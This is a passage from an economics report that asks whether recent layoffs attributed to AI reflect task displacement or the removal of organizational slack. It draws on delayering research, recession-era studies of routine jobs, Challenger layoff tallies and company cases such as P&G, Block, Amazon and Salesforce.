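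Studies of delayering differ more on headcount than on pay. A French study and Guadalupe and Wulf's study of US companies both found higher pay for at least some of the people who remained. In the US companies, division managers' total pay rose, as did the part tied to performance. Hours fell in the French firms that lost a layer, but the American data don't show whether the companies as a whole shrank. The French data can't show what would have happened if a firm had removed a layer while its business was healthy, which is closer to what large technology companies have done recently.

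### Hierarchies at firms that adopt AI

Research on AI and hierarchy also mostly predates generative AI. In *Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition*, Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2022) followed US public companies outside the technology sector from 2010 to 2018. They measured AI investment by the share of employees with AI skills, again using resumes. The AI of that period included machine learning systems that predict demand or recognize images.

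When AI specialists' share of a company's workforce grew by one standard deviation more, the share of junior employees rose by about 1.6 percentage points, while the shares of middle and senior managers fell by 0.8 and 0.7 points. The result held when the researchers excluded the AI specialists, and when they used only the differences in AI investment that came from how easily a company could recruit them.

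Middle managers' share of the workforce can fall without their number falling, because these companies were also growing. If their share fell from 20% to 19.2%, a company whose workforce grew by more than about 4% would still have more middle managers than before. Babina and colleagues found a change in the mix of employees, and a forecaster who reads it as displacement will base the forecast on job losses that may never have happened.

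They also checked whether a company's mix of junior, middle and senior staff predicted how much it later invested in AI, and found no significant link. This is useful evidence against one kind of confounding. If top-heavy companies had invested more in AI, they might have become flatter because they had more managers to lose. The finding doesn't rule out confounding by slack in general, since a company can have the usual proportion of managers and still have too many people at every level.

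Ewens and Giroud also found that companies reduced their number of layers after adopting AI. Their data cover 2016 to 2023, when hierarchies were getting flatter anyway. They interpret the result as support for the knowledge hierarchy theory, because easier access to information should reduce the need for managers to solve problems. As a check on the theory, they show that drug companies added layers when the pandemic raised demand for their products. But the AI result would look the same if a new chief executive bought AI and also removed a layer that had been unnecessary for years.

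Newer data extend into the generative AI period. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) links the AI spending of 21,559 US firms to their workforce records. The firms that spent most on AI grew their headcount by roughly 10% after adopting it, and their entry-level headcount by 12%. If a third of their staff were entry-level, the rest of their headcount grew by about 9%. These firms may therefore have become slightly more junior without cutting managers on average. Firms that are already growing are also likely to spend more on AI, so AI may not have caused the growth.

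### Recent cuts aimed at managers

Several of the best-known technology companies have set out to reduce their number of managers since 2023, mostly citing speed and cost. In March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT's release, Mark Zuckerberg told Meta's staff that the company would remove several layers of management and ask many managers to become individual contributors, who manage nobody. He said many managers had only a few direct reports, partly because Meta had kept spare capacity for growth it no longer expected. He generally didn't want any manager to have more than ten.

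This is an unusually clear account of slack. The extra capacity was a reasonable reserve while Meta was doubling in size, but it stopped being useful when the growth stopped. AI can't have been doing these managers' work, although a forecaster who started counting in 2023 would see the cuts coincide with the start of the generative AI period.

In September 2024, Andy Jassy asked each of Amazon's main divisions to raise its ratio of individual contributors to managers by at least 15% by the end of March 2025. He complained about meetings held to prepare for other meetings. A division can meet a target like this with few or no layoffs. For example, a division with 1,000 individual contributors and 143 managers, a ratio of about seven to one, could reach it by laying off 19 managers, which is less than 2% of its staff. It could also reach it by turning 17 managers into individual contributors,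 without laying anyone off.

By the same arithmetic, delayering probably doesn't explain much of Amazon's later layoffs, which cut nearly a tenth of its corporate workforce. With seven individual contributors to each manager, managers are an eighth of the staff, so Amazon would have lost about three-quarters of its managers if it had cut only managers. Most of the people who left were therefore probably not managers, unless Amazon had many more managers than in this example. Some may have lost their jobs because Amazon removed the layer above them and merged two teams, but removing layers can't by itself account for the number of layoffs.

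Google's cuts were narrower. In August 2025, Brian Welle, a Google vice president, told staff that the number of managers with teams of fewer than three people had fallen 35% in a year. He said Google wanted managers and executives to be a smaller share of its workforce over time. Many of the managers stayed at the company as individual contributors. Someone who manages two people probably spends most of the week on other work, so the cuts largely removed titles and some meetings. A study that identified managers by job title would still record a large drop in management just as Google was rolling out AI tools.

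A firm's announcement that it is removing layers of management doesn't show that the people it lays off are mostly managers. When Microsoft cut about 6,000 jobs in May 2025, it said that one aim was to reduce layers of management, but in Washington, its home state, software engineers were the largest group among those who received notice.

Meta's layoffs of May 2026 could instead narrow managers' spans, at least for a time. If Meta did want to shrink its teams by 60% because of AI, as *The Pulse* reported, a manager with ten engineers would be left with four. The company would have to merge teams and remove managers to get back to its old span, and those managers would lose their jobs because of the cuts below them.

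### What a missing manager tells a forecaster

A manager's job can disappear because AI takes over the coordinating, because the layer was slack, or because the firm cut the staff below. Spans of control help distinguish the third cause from the first two.

A hypothetical firm has 1,000 clerks and 125 managers, a span of eight clerks per manager. Two years after it buys an AI system, it has 800 clerks and 80 managers, a span of ten. At the old span, 800 clerks would need 100 managers, so 25 of the 45 lost managers went because there were fewer clerks to manage. The other 20 went because each remaining manager took on more clerks.

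The firm cut the 25 management jobs for the same reason it cut the clerks' jobs. If AI took over the clerks' work, the firm would need both the clerks and their managers again without it, so the managers' jobs count as task displacement even though no AI system manages anyone. If the clerks had too little to do before the AI arrived, the firm didn't need their managers either, and all 225 jobs were slack.

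The other 20 are harder to classify. One approach, based on the knowledge hierarchy model, is to look at the questions clerks pass up to managers. If AI does part of the coordinating, clerks should ask fewer questions, or each question should take less of a manager's time. If neither has changed, the managers either had spare time before or are now working longer hours or neglecting something.

| Why the job vanished | What else should change | Span of control | Would the firm need the manager back if it switched its AI off? |
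|---|---|---|---|
| AI does the coordinating | Staff pass up fewer questions, or managers spend less time on each | Wider | Yes |
| The layer was slack | Little, apart from the organization chart | Wider | No |
| The firm cut the staff below | Fewer people to manage | About the same | Only if it would need the staff back |

Many offices log the cases that clerks refer upward, so a firm could count them. Payroll records and resumes don't include these counts, so outside researchers can usually separate the 25 from the 20 but can't divide the 20 between AI and slack. Timing helps in some cases, because AI wasn't doing the coordinating if spans of control widened before the firm used AI for any of this work, as at Meta in 2023.

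If 14% of firms drop a layer in an ordinary year, as in the French data, and 20% of AI adopters do, AI might explain the six-point difference, and about 70% of the adopters that dropped a layer would have done so anyway. These numbers only illustrate the method, because a rate from French manufacturers with four possible layers doesn't apply to American companies with ten. Forecasters would need a base rate for similar firms, and they would have to subtract the firms that add layers, which in France were almost as numerous as those that dropped one.

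They would also need to know which layer the firm removed. In the firm with 10,000 frontline staff and a span of five, the layer just above the first-line managers has 400 people, and the layer two levels higher has 16. A firm that removed either one could accurately report cutting a layer of management.

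## Why do firms shed slack and adopt technology at the same time?

Subtracting the ordinary rate of delayering from the rate among AI adopters isolates AI's effect only if the effects of slack and AI are additive. Often they aren't, because reorganizing a department is expensive and firms prefer to do it once. Suppose an insurer has a department with ten people it doesn't need, and new software could take over the work of eight others. Each job costs $150,000 over the period its managers care about, so cutting the ten would save $1.5 million and cutting the eight would save $1.2 million. Reorganizing costs $2 million, mostly in managers' time, retraining and early mistakes. Neither saving covers that cost alone, but together they come to $2.7 million, so the insurer buys the software and cuts all 18 jobs.

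Without the software, all 18 people would have kept their jobs. They would also have kept them if the department had started without slack, because the insurer would not have bought the software. By the counterfactual test, then, AI and slack each caused all 18 cuts. Eight of the people were doing needed work, so their cuts count as task displacement, and the other ten count as AI-triggered slack removal. But a forecaster who applied this split to a similar insurer without slack would predict eight displaced workers when the right number is zero.

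The two causes also tend to have the same trigger. A sudden fall in sales can push a firm to cut workers it never needed and, in the same months, install technology it had put off buying. Economists have studied this mostly in recessions, and with machines and office software that long predate generative AI.

### Routine jobs disappear in recessions

Economists call a job routine if people do it by following a fairly small set of well-defined instructions, as bank tellers, secretaries, travel agents and machine operators do. Jobs that need flexibility, creativity, problem-solving or dealing with people are non-routine, whether they pay well, like programming, or badly, like cleaning. Most routine jobs are in the middle of the wage scale, and computers or cheaper workers abroad can do many of them. In the US, routine jobs fell from about 56% of employment in 1982 to 42% in 2017.

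Jaimovich and Siu showed in *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* (2012) that this decline in routine jobs came in bursts. In the 2018 revision, they found that routine jobs per head fell by about a quarter between 1990 and 2017. About 88% of the fall came during the recessions of 1990–91, 2001 and 2007–09 or within six months of them, though those windows cover only about a fifth of the period. Routine jobs also fell in recessions before 1990 and began to recover within seven months of the recession's end, but the jobs lost after 1990 did not come back.

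Jaimovich and Siu calculated what total employment would have been if routine jobs had recovered after each recession the way they used to.

| Recession ending in | Share of lost jobs that were routine | Months until total employment stopped falling | Months if routine jobs had recovered as before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 89% | 17 | 5 |
| 2001 | 91% | 23 | 5 |
| 2009 | 94% | 23 | 7 |

The decline of manufacturing can't explain the pattern, because it accounts for only 37% of the lost routine jobs. Education doesn't explain it either. High school graduates lost routine jobs in all three recessions and didn't get them back, but their losses in non-routine jobs were small.

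Jaimovich and Siu inferred the role of technology from the kind of job that disappeared. They measured neither technology nor slack. A firm that laid off a third of its typists in 2009 and never replaced them may have bought better software, or its managers may have realized that nobody needed most of the typing. In either case, the layoffs would count as routine jobs lost in a recession.

Three recessions are also a small sample, and economists disagree about why the recoveries were slow. Foote and Ryan (2012) argued that large shocks to the whole economy were responsible, and that the loss of routine jobs played only a minor part. Gaggl and Kaufmann (2015) responded with a stricter test in *The Cyclical Component of Labor Market Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*. They grouped occupations by how their employment moved over the business cycle, without using information about tasks, and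 got two groups that almost matched the routine and non-routine ones. Around 1990, the routine group's typical employment loss in a recession rose from 0.7% to 1.3% a quarter, and the group stopped growing during expansions.

Those results mostly support Jaimovich and Siu. But non-routine jobs also grew only half as fast in good times after 1990, so something broader than routine technology may have changed. *What explains the recent jobless recoveries* reports no general consensus on the cause. It lists an overhang of employees, which is close to overhiring, as one explanation.

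### Employers asked for more skill where the recession was worse

Job advertisements provide more direct evidence that firms changed how they worked during the last of these recessions. Hershbein and Kahn (2016), in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, analyzed 87 million online ads from 2007 and from 2010 to 2015. They predicted how badly the recession would hit each US metropolitan area from its pre-recession mix of industries, so that local firms' decisions to buy new technology could not affect the measure. They then compared how ads changed in harder-hit and less-hit areas.

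By 2010, the share of job ads with an education requirement had risen 5.4 percentage points more in an area hit hard by the Great Recession than in a lightly hit one. The share asking for computer or analytical skills had risen about 3 points more. Most of the change was within occupations, so employers were asking more of people in the same kind of job. In 2015, when most measures of local labor markets had recovered, 76% of the education gap remained. Among listed companies, those that raised their requirements most also added the most equipment and other capital. In a revised version of the study, Hershbein and Kahn found the largest effects in routine office and sales jobs.

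Modestino, Shoag and Ballance instead argued from the early data that employers were choosier because so many people were looking for work. Hershbein and Kahn agree that this happened in some low-skilled jobs, where the higher requirements faded, but think it can't explain requirements that lasted five years into the recovery. The database has no ads from 2008 or 2009 and includes too few low-skilled jobs. The national share of ads with an education requirement rose from 34% in 2007 to an average of 57% in 2010–15, so the recession's severity accounts for only part of the change.

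A job ad describes the job a firm wants to fill and gives little information about the jobs it cut. If a firm had three bookkeepers with enough work for two, it might lay off all three in 2009 and advertise in 2011 for one with a degree and good spreadsheet skills. The firm would have cut one unneeded job and replaced another with software. The ad would look the same if the firm had needed all three bookkeepers and software had replaced two of them.

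### Why firms put off reorganizing

Firms that know they have unneeded staff could cut them at any time, so it isn't obvious why they would wait for a recession. Koenders and Rogerson's *Organizational Dynamics Over the Business Cycle* (2005) offers an explanation based on managers' time.

In their model, a firm starts small and efficient. If demand for its product takes off, it switches to a way of working that suits a larger scale, and in doing so it acquires waste, such as duplicated effort and unnecessary tasks. The staff it employs is then

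staff = h(y) + φ

where h(y) is the number of people needed to produce output y, and φ is the number who add nothing. The waste comes from poor organization and not from lazy workers, and it is almost exactly what organizational slack means for labor.

The firm's manager can spend each period either helping production or reorganizing. While the manager reorganizes, production suffers, and the firm needs

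staff = (1 + η) × h(y) + φ

where η is the efficiency lost for lack of the manager's attention. Each period of reorganizing has some chance of success, and success removes φ for good.

The cost of reorganizing therefore depends on how busy the firm is, but the benefit doesn't. Suppose φ is 50 people, η is 5%, and a quarter spent reorganizing has a 5% chance of success. If success saves 50 people for 16 quarters, the expected benefit is 40 quarters of one person's work. In a boom, when the firm needs 1,000 people for its output, reorganizing costs the work of 50, so the manager puts it off. In a slump, when it needs 700, reorganizing costs the work of 35, and the manager goes ahead. (This ignores the possibility of waiting for an even quieter quarter, which Koenders and Rogerson include.)

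The longer a boom lasts, the more firms grow, acquire waste and put off removing it. When the slump comes, they all start reorganizing, but some take longer than others to succeed. Koenders and Rogerson illustrated this with a model in which recovering demand adds jobs at a steady rate while successful reorganizations remove them. In their example, job cuts exceed new jobs for about eight periods if 30% of firms enter the slump with waste and about 14 periods if 40% do, although demand recovers at the same speed in both cases. If every reorganization succeeded immediately, employment would fall sharply once and then grow steadily.

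The model fits the long delays after the 1991 and 2001 recessions, which both followed long expansions. But a theory that links slow recoveries to long booms should also fit 1970, which followed the long boom of the 1960s. In the raw figures, employment recovered normally after 1970. Its long-run trend was rising fast at the time, as baby boomers and more women took jobs. After Koenders and Rogerson removed that trend, employment in the 1970 recovery turned up three quarters after output. The lag was six quarters in 1991 and seven in 2001, and at most one in the other five recoveries since 1950.

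The 1970 lag is still only half as long as the later two. The gap closed when Koenders and Rogerson measured the lag from the point where output fell below trend. They admit this choice was ad hoc and call their evidence only suggestive. In a comment, Fernando Alvarez (2005) pointed out that they had used a survey of employers, which showed a much larger fall in employment around 2001 than the survey of households did. He also noted that their model is mostly about firings, which vary less over the business cycle than hirings.

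Koenders and Rogerson's answer to the last point is that a firm that expects to need its spare workers again as it grows may keep them and let headcount fall as people leave, so the slack shows up as a long period of little hiring. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues likewise expected most of AI's effect on jobs to come through reduced hiring. A forecaster who sees few layoffs and few vacancies therefore can't conclude either that firms have no slack or that AI is replacing new recruits.

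### Labor hoarding

Labor hoarding, by contrast, leaves a firm with the fewest unneeded people in a boom and the most at the bottom of a recession, when it keeps trained staff with too little to do. *The Genealogy of the Labor Hoarding Concept* (Biddle 2014) traces the idea to the early 1960s, when economists were trying to explain why output per worker fell in recessions. A 1999 textbook that Biddle quotes applies the term particularly to managers, executives and skilled workers, whom firms have paid a lot to recruit and train.

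The best-known direct evidence of labor hoarding comes from Jon Fay and James Medoff, who asked managers of 168 US manufacturing plants about their most recent slump. *Excess Labor and the Business Cycle* (Fair, 1984) reports that the typical plant paid for about 8% more blue-collar hours than production needed. Some of those hours went to other useful work, leaving about 5% as hoarded labor. Fair estimated from national data that excess hours were 4.5% in late 1980 and 5.5% in early 1982. He also estimated that firms shed about 14% of their excess workers each quarter, other things being equal, so about half are gone in a little over a year.

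The two theories predict different things for the years after a downturn.

| | Labor hoarding | Delayed reorganization |
|---|---|---|
| When slack is largest | Bottom of the recession | End of a long boom |
| Output per worker in the downturn | Falls | Dips, then rises as reorganizations succeed |
| When sales return to their old level | Spare staff are busy again, and the firm rehires for most jobs it did cut | The firm needs fewer people than before and doesn't rehire |

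Both explanations can be true, for different firms or in different periods. Berger (2012), in *Countercyclical Restructuring and Jobless Recoveries*, notes that after the 1980s output per worker no longer reliably fell in recessions. He argues that firms get "fat" in booms and lay off their unproductive workers in recessions. Barth and coauthors found that US firms, unlike firms in most other rich countries, cut jobs by proportionately more than output in the recession of 2007–09. US manufacturers were an exception, cutting jobs by proportionately less than output.

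Rising output per worker after layoffs isn't proof of slack, though. In the first half of the 20th century, economists expected output per worker to rise in recessions because employers dismissed the weakest workers first and the rest worked harder for fear of losing their jobs. Biddle describes how Paul Douglas supported this view with figures from Akron's tire factories, where daily output per worker doubled between the start of 1920 and the middle of 1921. If fear explains part of such a rise, some of the gain may disappear when jobs become easier to find, and the firm may have to hire again.

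### From cheap money to ChatGPT

Since 2020, US firms have gone through a boom, a tightening of credit and the arrival of a new technology in quick succession. Interest rates were near zero until March 2022, and demand for workers was very high. Job postings on Indeed in January 2022 were 61.9% above their February 2020 level, according to Fortune's *The pandemic is having a lasting impact on job growth* (2022). BenefitsPRO's *Job vacancies reach historic highs giving job seekers bargaining power* (2022) gives 11.5 million vacancies for March 2022, up from 6.2 million two years earlier, though pandemic shutdowns began in the month of the earlier figure. The Federal Reserve started to raise its interest rate in March 2022, and the rate passed 5% in 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, eight months after the first increase.

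The model of delayed reorganization fits part of this. In the model, waste appears when a firm outgrows its old structure, and firms such as Amazon and Meta had roughly doubled in size. But no US recession followed the rate increases. Higher interest rates are also, by themselves, a reason to postpone reorganizing, as Koenders and Rogerson point out, because its costs come now and its savings come later. A saving of $1 million a year for ten years is worth $10 million at an interest rate of zero and about $7.7 million at 5%. The rate increases more plausibly led firms to reorganize by making growth less valuable. Managers had fewer new projects to staff, so they had more time to reorganize, and the people hired for such projects had less to do.

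Overhiring during the boom would distort studies of AI if the occupations that grew most were also the most exposed to AI, as the Brookings review suggested they might be. Suppose a group of firms employed 100 programmers in early 2020 and 130 in late 2022, but needed only 110. If they cut back to 110 by 2025, an economist who starts counting at ChatGPT's release will see programming jobs fall by about 15%. If the same firms hired only the warehouse workers they needed, warehouse jobs won't fall. The economist will find that jobs fell only in the occupation exposed to AI, even if AI caused none of the decline.

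This overlap fits large technology firms, which hired quickly and employ many programmers and other office staff with high exposure scores, but it is less certain elsewhere. Nationally, the shortage of workers was worst in leisure and hospitality, where 9.7% of jobs were vacant in March 2022, compared with 7.1% overall. AI can do little of the cooking, cleaning and serving in those jobs. Vacancies are also an imperfect sign of overhiring, because they count jobs that firms had not filled. Forecasters should check for the overlap in each occupation rather than assume it across the whole economy.

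Evidence from past recessions is also an imperfect guide to who loses jobs now. Jaimovich and Siu classed programmers, managers and financial analysts as non-routine, and employment in such jobs barely fell in those recessions. Cuts to these jobs since 2022 would break from that pattern. This could be because AI can do some non-routine work that earlier software could not, or because firms overhired in these jobs and not in routine ones.

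### How AI can prompt slack removal

In the insurer's case, AI prompted slack removal by sharing the cost of one reorganization. There are four other ways it could do so.

Investors may demand cuts because they believe AI should make them possible, regardless of how well a firm's own AI works. There is good evidence, especially from the iron ore mines, that outside pressure makes firms shed slack. The evidence that AI creates such pressure is weaker and consists mostly of reports about particular companies, such as Michigan Public's account of Amazon.

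AI also gives executives an acceptable reason for cuts they already wanted. Layoffs damage a firm's reputation and its staff's morale. Hershbein and Kahn mention that a large enough fall in demand can make layoffs worthwhile despite the stigma. A company with record revenue can't blame a recession, but it can say that technology is changing how it works. The evidence is mostly opinion, like Andreessen's, and cases where firms gave staff and investors different explanations. Outsiders can rarely distinguish this channel from AI washing, because they don't know which cuts the board would have approved without AI as a reason.

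The third channel is better information. Koenders and Rogerson assume that a firm knows how much waste it has, but note that real firms may have to find out. Preparing to automate a process forces managers to list who does what and how long it takes, which can reveal waste, as with the sales report that nobody read. This mechanism is plausible, but its size is unknown. Better information doesn't always lead to cuts, as the growth of the Indian textile mills showed.

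Finally, firms may cut jobs to pay for AI. The most direct evidence for any of the four explanations is the research Ma described, which found that some listed companies laid people off before investing in AI. But firms that build AI spend far more on it than firms that buy it. If a company spends $100 billion a year on data centers and cuts 30,000 jobs that cost $200,000 each, it saves $6 billion. That is only 6% of the spending, too little to fund it, though the cuts may reassure investors about profits. A bank that buys AI assistants for 1,000 employees at $30 a month each spends $360,000 a year, less than the cost of two such jobs. Cutting jobs to pay for AI is therefore a plausible motive mainly at companies with very large AI budgets.

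A firm that needs cash for AI spending may also cut people whose work it needs, such as a team whose product won't earn money for five years. Those cuts reduce future output, so they are not slack removal.

Each channel should leave a somewhat different pattern in the data.

| Channel | Pattern to look for |
|---|---|
| Investor pressure | Listed firms cut more than private firms that use AI equally; cuts cluster around financial results |
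| Acceptable reason | Firms credit AI for cuts in jobs where they barely use it; announcements follow those of competitors |
| Better information | Cuts come after managers map a process but before the software is in use; jobs don't return if the project fails |
| Need to fund AI | Cuts rise with AI spending and include jobs with low AI exposure |

These patterns overlap, since a listed company with a large AI budget is likely to face investor pressure too. A weak link between job cuts and AI exposure would be consistent with all four channels, and also with ordinary slack removal unrelated to AI. The channels also differ in how long they can last. Mapping a process reveals its unneeded jobs once, but investor pressure could continue as long as investors expect AI to raise profits, and could push firms to keep cutting jobs after their slack is gone.

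## What do the layoffs blamed on AI show?

The most widely quoted tally of the reasons companies give for cutting jobs comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that employers pay to help laid-off staff find new work. It publishes a monthly report on the job cuts that US employers announce, and since 2023 it has counted those blamed on AI separately.

In November 2026, employers cited AI for 20,992 job cuts, 28% of that month's total, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). They cited it for 142,393 cuts in the first 11 months of the year, 160% more than in the same months of 2025. Employers have attributed 214,218 cuts to AI since 2023, about two-thirds of them in 2026.

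| Period | All announced cuts | Cuts blamed on AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | About 1.2 million | 54,836 | 4.5% |
| January to July 2026 | 477,033 | 112,713 | 24% |
| August to October 2026 | 140,156 | 8,688 | 6% |
| November 2026 | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January to November 2026 | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

The share of layoffs blamed on AI has been unsteady. It was 40% in May, going by CME Group's (2026) figures, and by June AI had been the leading reason for four months in a row, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026). Then its share fell almost to zero for three months. These swings must mostly reflect which large companies happened to make announcements and what they chose to say, since AI didn't become less capable over the summer.

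While the AI count rose, total announced cuts fell by 41%, from 1,170,821 in the first 11 months of 2025 to 692,510 a year later. Most of that fall was in government job cuts. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, puts these at 23,794, down 92%, which implies about 297,000 a year earlier. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026) lists DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting drive, as the leading reason for cuts in 2025. Excluding government, announced cuts fell by about 23%.

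Outside government, cuts blamed on AI rose by about 88,000 while cuts blamed on everything else fell by roughly 290,000. We can't tell from these totals whether companies started to blame AI for cuts they used to blame on restructuring or the economy, or whether AI displaced more people in a year when other causes of layoffs were easing.

### How a job cut gets its label

Challenger's researchers work from public statements and government filings, according to HR Dive. They record the reason the employer gives and don't investigate whether it is true. If a company says nothing about AI, they list its job cuts under another heading, such as restructuring, closing or economic conditions.

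One of those headings is "technological update". In the first half of 2025, Challenger counted 20,000 cuts under technology-related factors such as automation and only 75 under AI. Andy Challenger, an executive there, suspected that the technology count included some AI cuts. In the second half of the year, the AI count was almost 55,000. AI tools improved in 2025, but not enough to displace 700 times as many people in the second half as in the first. Much of the jump must come from companies becoming more willing to cite AI.

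The report also counts announced cuts rather than separations, the economists' term for people leaving their jobs. CME Group warns that the report doesn't distinguish between cuts planned for the near future and those planned for later. A company may abandon its plan, or meet its target by not replacing people who resign. The count can also be too low, since many employers cut jobs without announcing anything.

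In the week before Challenger published its November figures, 181,000 people filed first claims for unemployment benefits, the fewest since 1969, according to Marketplace's *First-time claims for unemployment are at historic lows, but layoffs could grow* (2026). That makes a hidden wave of layoffs unlikely, but it is weak evidence about hiring freezes.

### Procter & Gamble's plan to 2030

A single announcement can make a large difference to a monthly count, as one did in November. On November 19, Procter & Gamble told investors that it would cut 20 to 30% of its product-supply workforce by 2030 as it automates manufacturing and logistics. It did not say how many jobs that would be, according to Sellers (2026), in *P&G's automation push puts up to 30% of supply jobs at risk*. The company had earlier said it had 52,000 staff in these areas across 35 countries, according to trend's *Procter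 & Gamble will bis 2030 durch Jobabbau 10 Mrd. sparen* (2026), so the plan covers roughly 10,400 to 15,600 jobs, not counting contractors.

Challenger's November figures include 16,807 cuts in consumer products, the most in any month since at least 2012, and 15,790 in Ohio, where P&G has its headquarters. A year earlier, the Ohio figure was 1,380. Challenger seems very likely to have counted most of P&G's planned cuts in one month and one state. If it also attributed those cuts to AI, which P&G named among its reasons, P&G accounts for between half and three-quarters of all the cuts blamed on AI in November. Yet only 28% of P&G's employees work in the US, according to P&G (2026), and most of the jobs to be cut should still exist next year.

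Some jobs may go without layoffs. If 5% of the staff resign or retire each year and P&G replaces none of them, the workforce shrinks by 19% in four years, just short of the low end of the target.

P&G is not an obvious case of overhiring. It had about 97,000 employees in 2019 and just over 108,000 in 2025, before a restructuring program cut that to 104,000 by June 2026. Sales grew 3% in the year to June, or 1% excluding currency effects and acquisitions, according to P&G (2026). The company also expects higher commodity costs to reduce its after-tax profit by about $1.4 billion this fiscal year. Brian Jacobsen, a strategist at a wealth management firm, questioned how much of the promised $10 billion in savings would be new efficiency and how much would offset higher energy and freight costs.

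The automation is real, but not all of it is AI. P&G has worked on the program, Supply 3.0, for several years, and Morningstar's *P&G to Cut Up to 30% of Product-Supply Workers Amid Automation Push* (2026) describes it as a mix of digitizing, automation, training and steadier supply. Machines that take over packing would displace packers, but a forecaster estimating how language models affect employment should leave those packers out. For now the plan is the company's own forecast of displacement, which outsiders will be able to compare with plant headcounts and output as 2030 approaches.

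P&G's earlier plan, from June 2025, looks more like slack removal. It would cut up to 7,000 non-manufacturing roles, about one in seven, and P&G describes it as making roles broader and teams smaller, with the help of digitization and automation. The Great Lakes iron ore mines also introduced broader roles and smaller teams in the 1980s, without AI.

### Block

Block, which owns the payment businesses Square and Cash App, has probably made the largest cut, relative to its size, that a company has tied directly to AI. On February 26, 2026, it announced a reduction from over 10,000 people to just under 6,000 in its *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026). Jack Dorsey, who runs the company, told analysts that the cut followed "one of our strongest years" (*Q4 2025 Prepared Remarks*). He argued that AI tools let smaller teams do more.

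Block, then called Square, reported 3,835 full-time employees at the end of 2019. By late 2023 it had 13,000, and Dorsey wrote that the company had grown much faster than its business, according to Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*. This sounds like an admission of overhiring. Even after the cut, Block is more than 50% larger than it was before the pandemic.

Block's gross profit, which is revenue minus the direct cost of what it sells, rose from about $1.9 billion in 2019 to $7.5 billion in 2023. Gross profit per employee rose from roughly $490,000 to $580,000, which is no change after inflation. By this measure, the company had no more slack in 2023 than in 2019. It could still have had a lot, because software handles most of the extra work when a payments company grows, so it shouldn't need four times the staff to handle four times the business.

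The 2026 forecast is $12.63 billion of gross profit, or about $2.1 million for each of 6,000 people. It is unclear how much of the change in gross profit per person came from AI.

Block had its own AI tool, Goose, well before the cut, and Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey's Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) reports heavy investment in AI. Amrita Ahuja, Block's finance chief, told analysts that each engineer was shipping over 40% more code than in September. Taken at face value, a 40% gain would let Block ship the same code with 29% fewer engineers. But Block cut about 40% of its whole workforce, including many people who don't write code, so the gain would not explain the whole cut. Lines of code are also a poor measure of output, since a tool that writes long programs will score well.

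The rest was probably coming anyway, though more slowly. Block laid off about 1,000 people in January 2024 and 931 in March 2025. Early in February 2026, before Dorsey's announcement, Fortune (2026) reported that up to 10% of the staff were at risk in annual performance reviews. If Block had gone on cutting 1,000 jobs a year without AI, it would have taken four years to cut as many as it did in one day. On that assumption, AI caused about half of the cuts in a two-year forecast, mostly by bringing them forward, and almost none in a four-year forecast. These figures extrapolate from only three rounds, but they show that the share of the cut attributed to AI depends on the forecast period.

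Block's growth after the layoffs doesn't establish whether it cut too many people. *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services* (Adams, 2026) reports that Dorsey said in August that the company was developing and shipping products faster than before. Third-quarter gross profit rose 22%. However, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) attributes most of the improvement in operating profit to lending through Cash App, where new consumer loans grew by 40% to $19 billion. A company can expand lending with few extra staff by putting more money at risk, and some of the bad loans only show up later. Loan losses were already rising, and Block set aside a large sum for legal claims. Neither the losses nor the legal claims can be traced to the layoffs, but a company that had cut too many people who check risks would also report fast growth first and losses afterward.

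Dorsey's emphasis shifted over the year. By December he was explaining the layoffs by pointing to a chain of command that slowed information down and a model with fewer bosses, according to Qué!'s *Jack Dorsey despidos* (2026). This is consistent with his February message to staff, which had also called for flatter teams. But an unnecessary chain of command is slack, and Block could have removed it in 2022.

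In November 2026 Block cut more jobs, though Dorsey had said in February that he wanted to avoid repeated rounds. The cuts affected teams in customer operations, risk operations and learning. The internal notice, seen by Business Insider, referred to better tools for routine tasks but didn't mention AI. Of all Block's layoffs, these may be the closest to task displacement, yet Challenger could easily attribute them to a cause other than AI.

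### Amazon and Salesforce

Many people doubt the AI label because Amazon gave contradictory explanations for its layoffs. Its workforce doubled from about 800,000 in 2019 to 1.6 million in 2021, but most of the new employees worked in warehouses and delivery. The layoffs fell on a corporate workforce of about 350,000, and the total headcount doesn't show how much that group had grown. The earlier layoffs are better evidence of overhiring in the offices. Amazon cut 27,000 mostly corporate jobs between late 2022 and early 2023, too soon for generative AI to have taken over the work.

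Amazon does use AI to save labor. In 2024 Jassy said that its coding assistant had saved the equivalent of 4,500 developer-years by upgrading old software. But the upgrades were a one-time job that the company might otherwise have postponed for years, in which case automating them wouldn't have made any engineers unnecessary. According to CNBC, engineers made up nearly 40% of the cuts listed in the notices Amazon filed in four states after the October 2025 round. That share is consistent with coding tools displacing engineers, but also with Amazon having too many engineers regardless of AI.

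Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, is a better-documented case. In September 2025 its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said on a podcast that he had cut customer support from 9,000 people to about 5,000 because AI agents were answering customers. The agents had handled about 1.5 million conversations, roughly as many as the human staff in the same period, and received similar satisfaction scores.

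If AI takes the easier half of the conversations, the company should still need somewhat more than half of its staff, which is consistent with the 56% it kept. The company said that it received fewer support cases, had stopped replacing support engineers who left, and had moved hundreds of people into other work, such as sales. This is what we should expect from task displacement, and unlike at Block or Amazon, the work that the software did could be counted.

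Benioff's account still calls for caution, partly because Salesforce sells the software, so he was advertising as well as reporting. The company had also grown from 49,000 employees in January 2020 to 79,000 three years later, and Benioff said in January 2023 that it had hired too many people. If the support teams had spare capacity before the AI arrived, some of the 4,000 jobs were slack. Records of how many cases each person handled in, say, 2019, 2023 and 2025 would show whether they did, and Salesforce must have them.

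| Company | Staff before the pandemic | Peak | Cut | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
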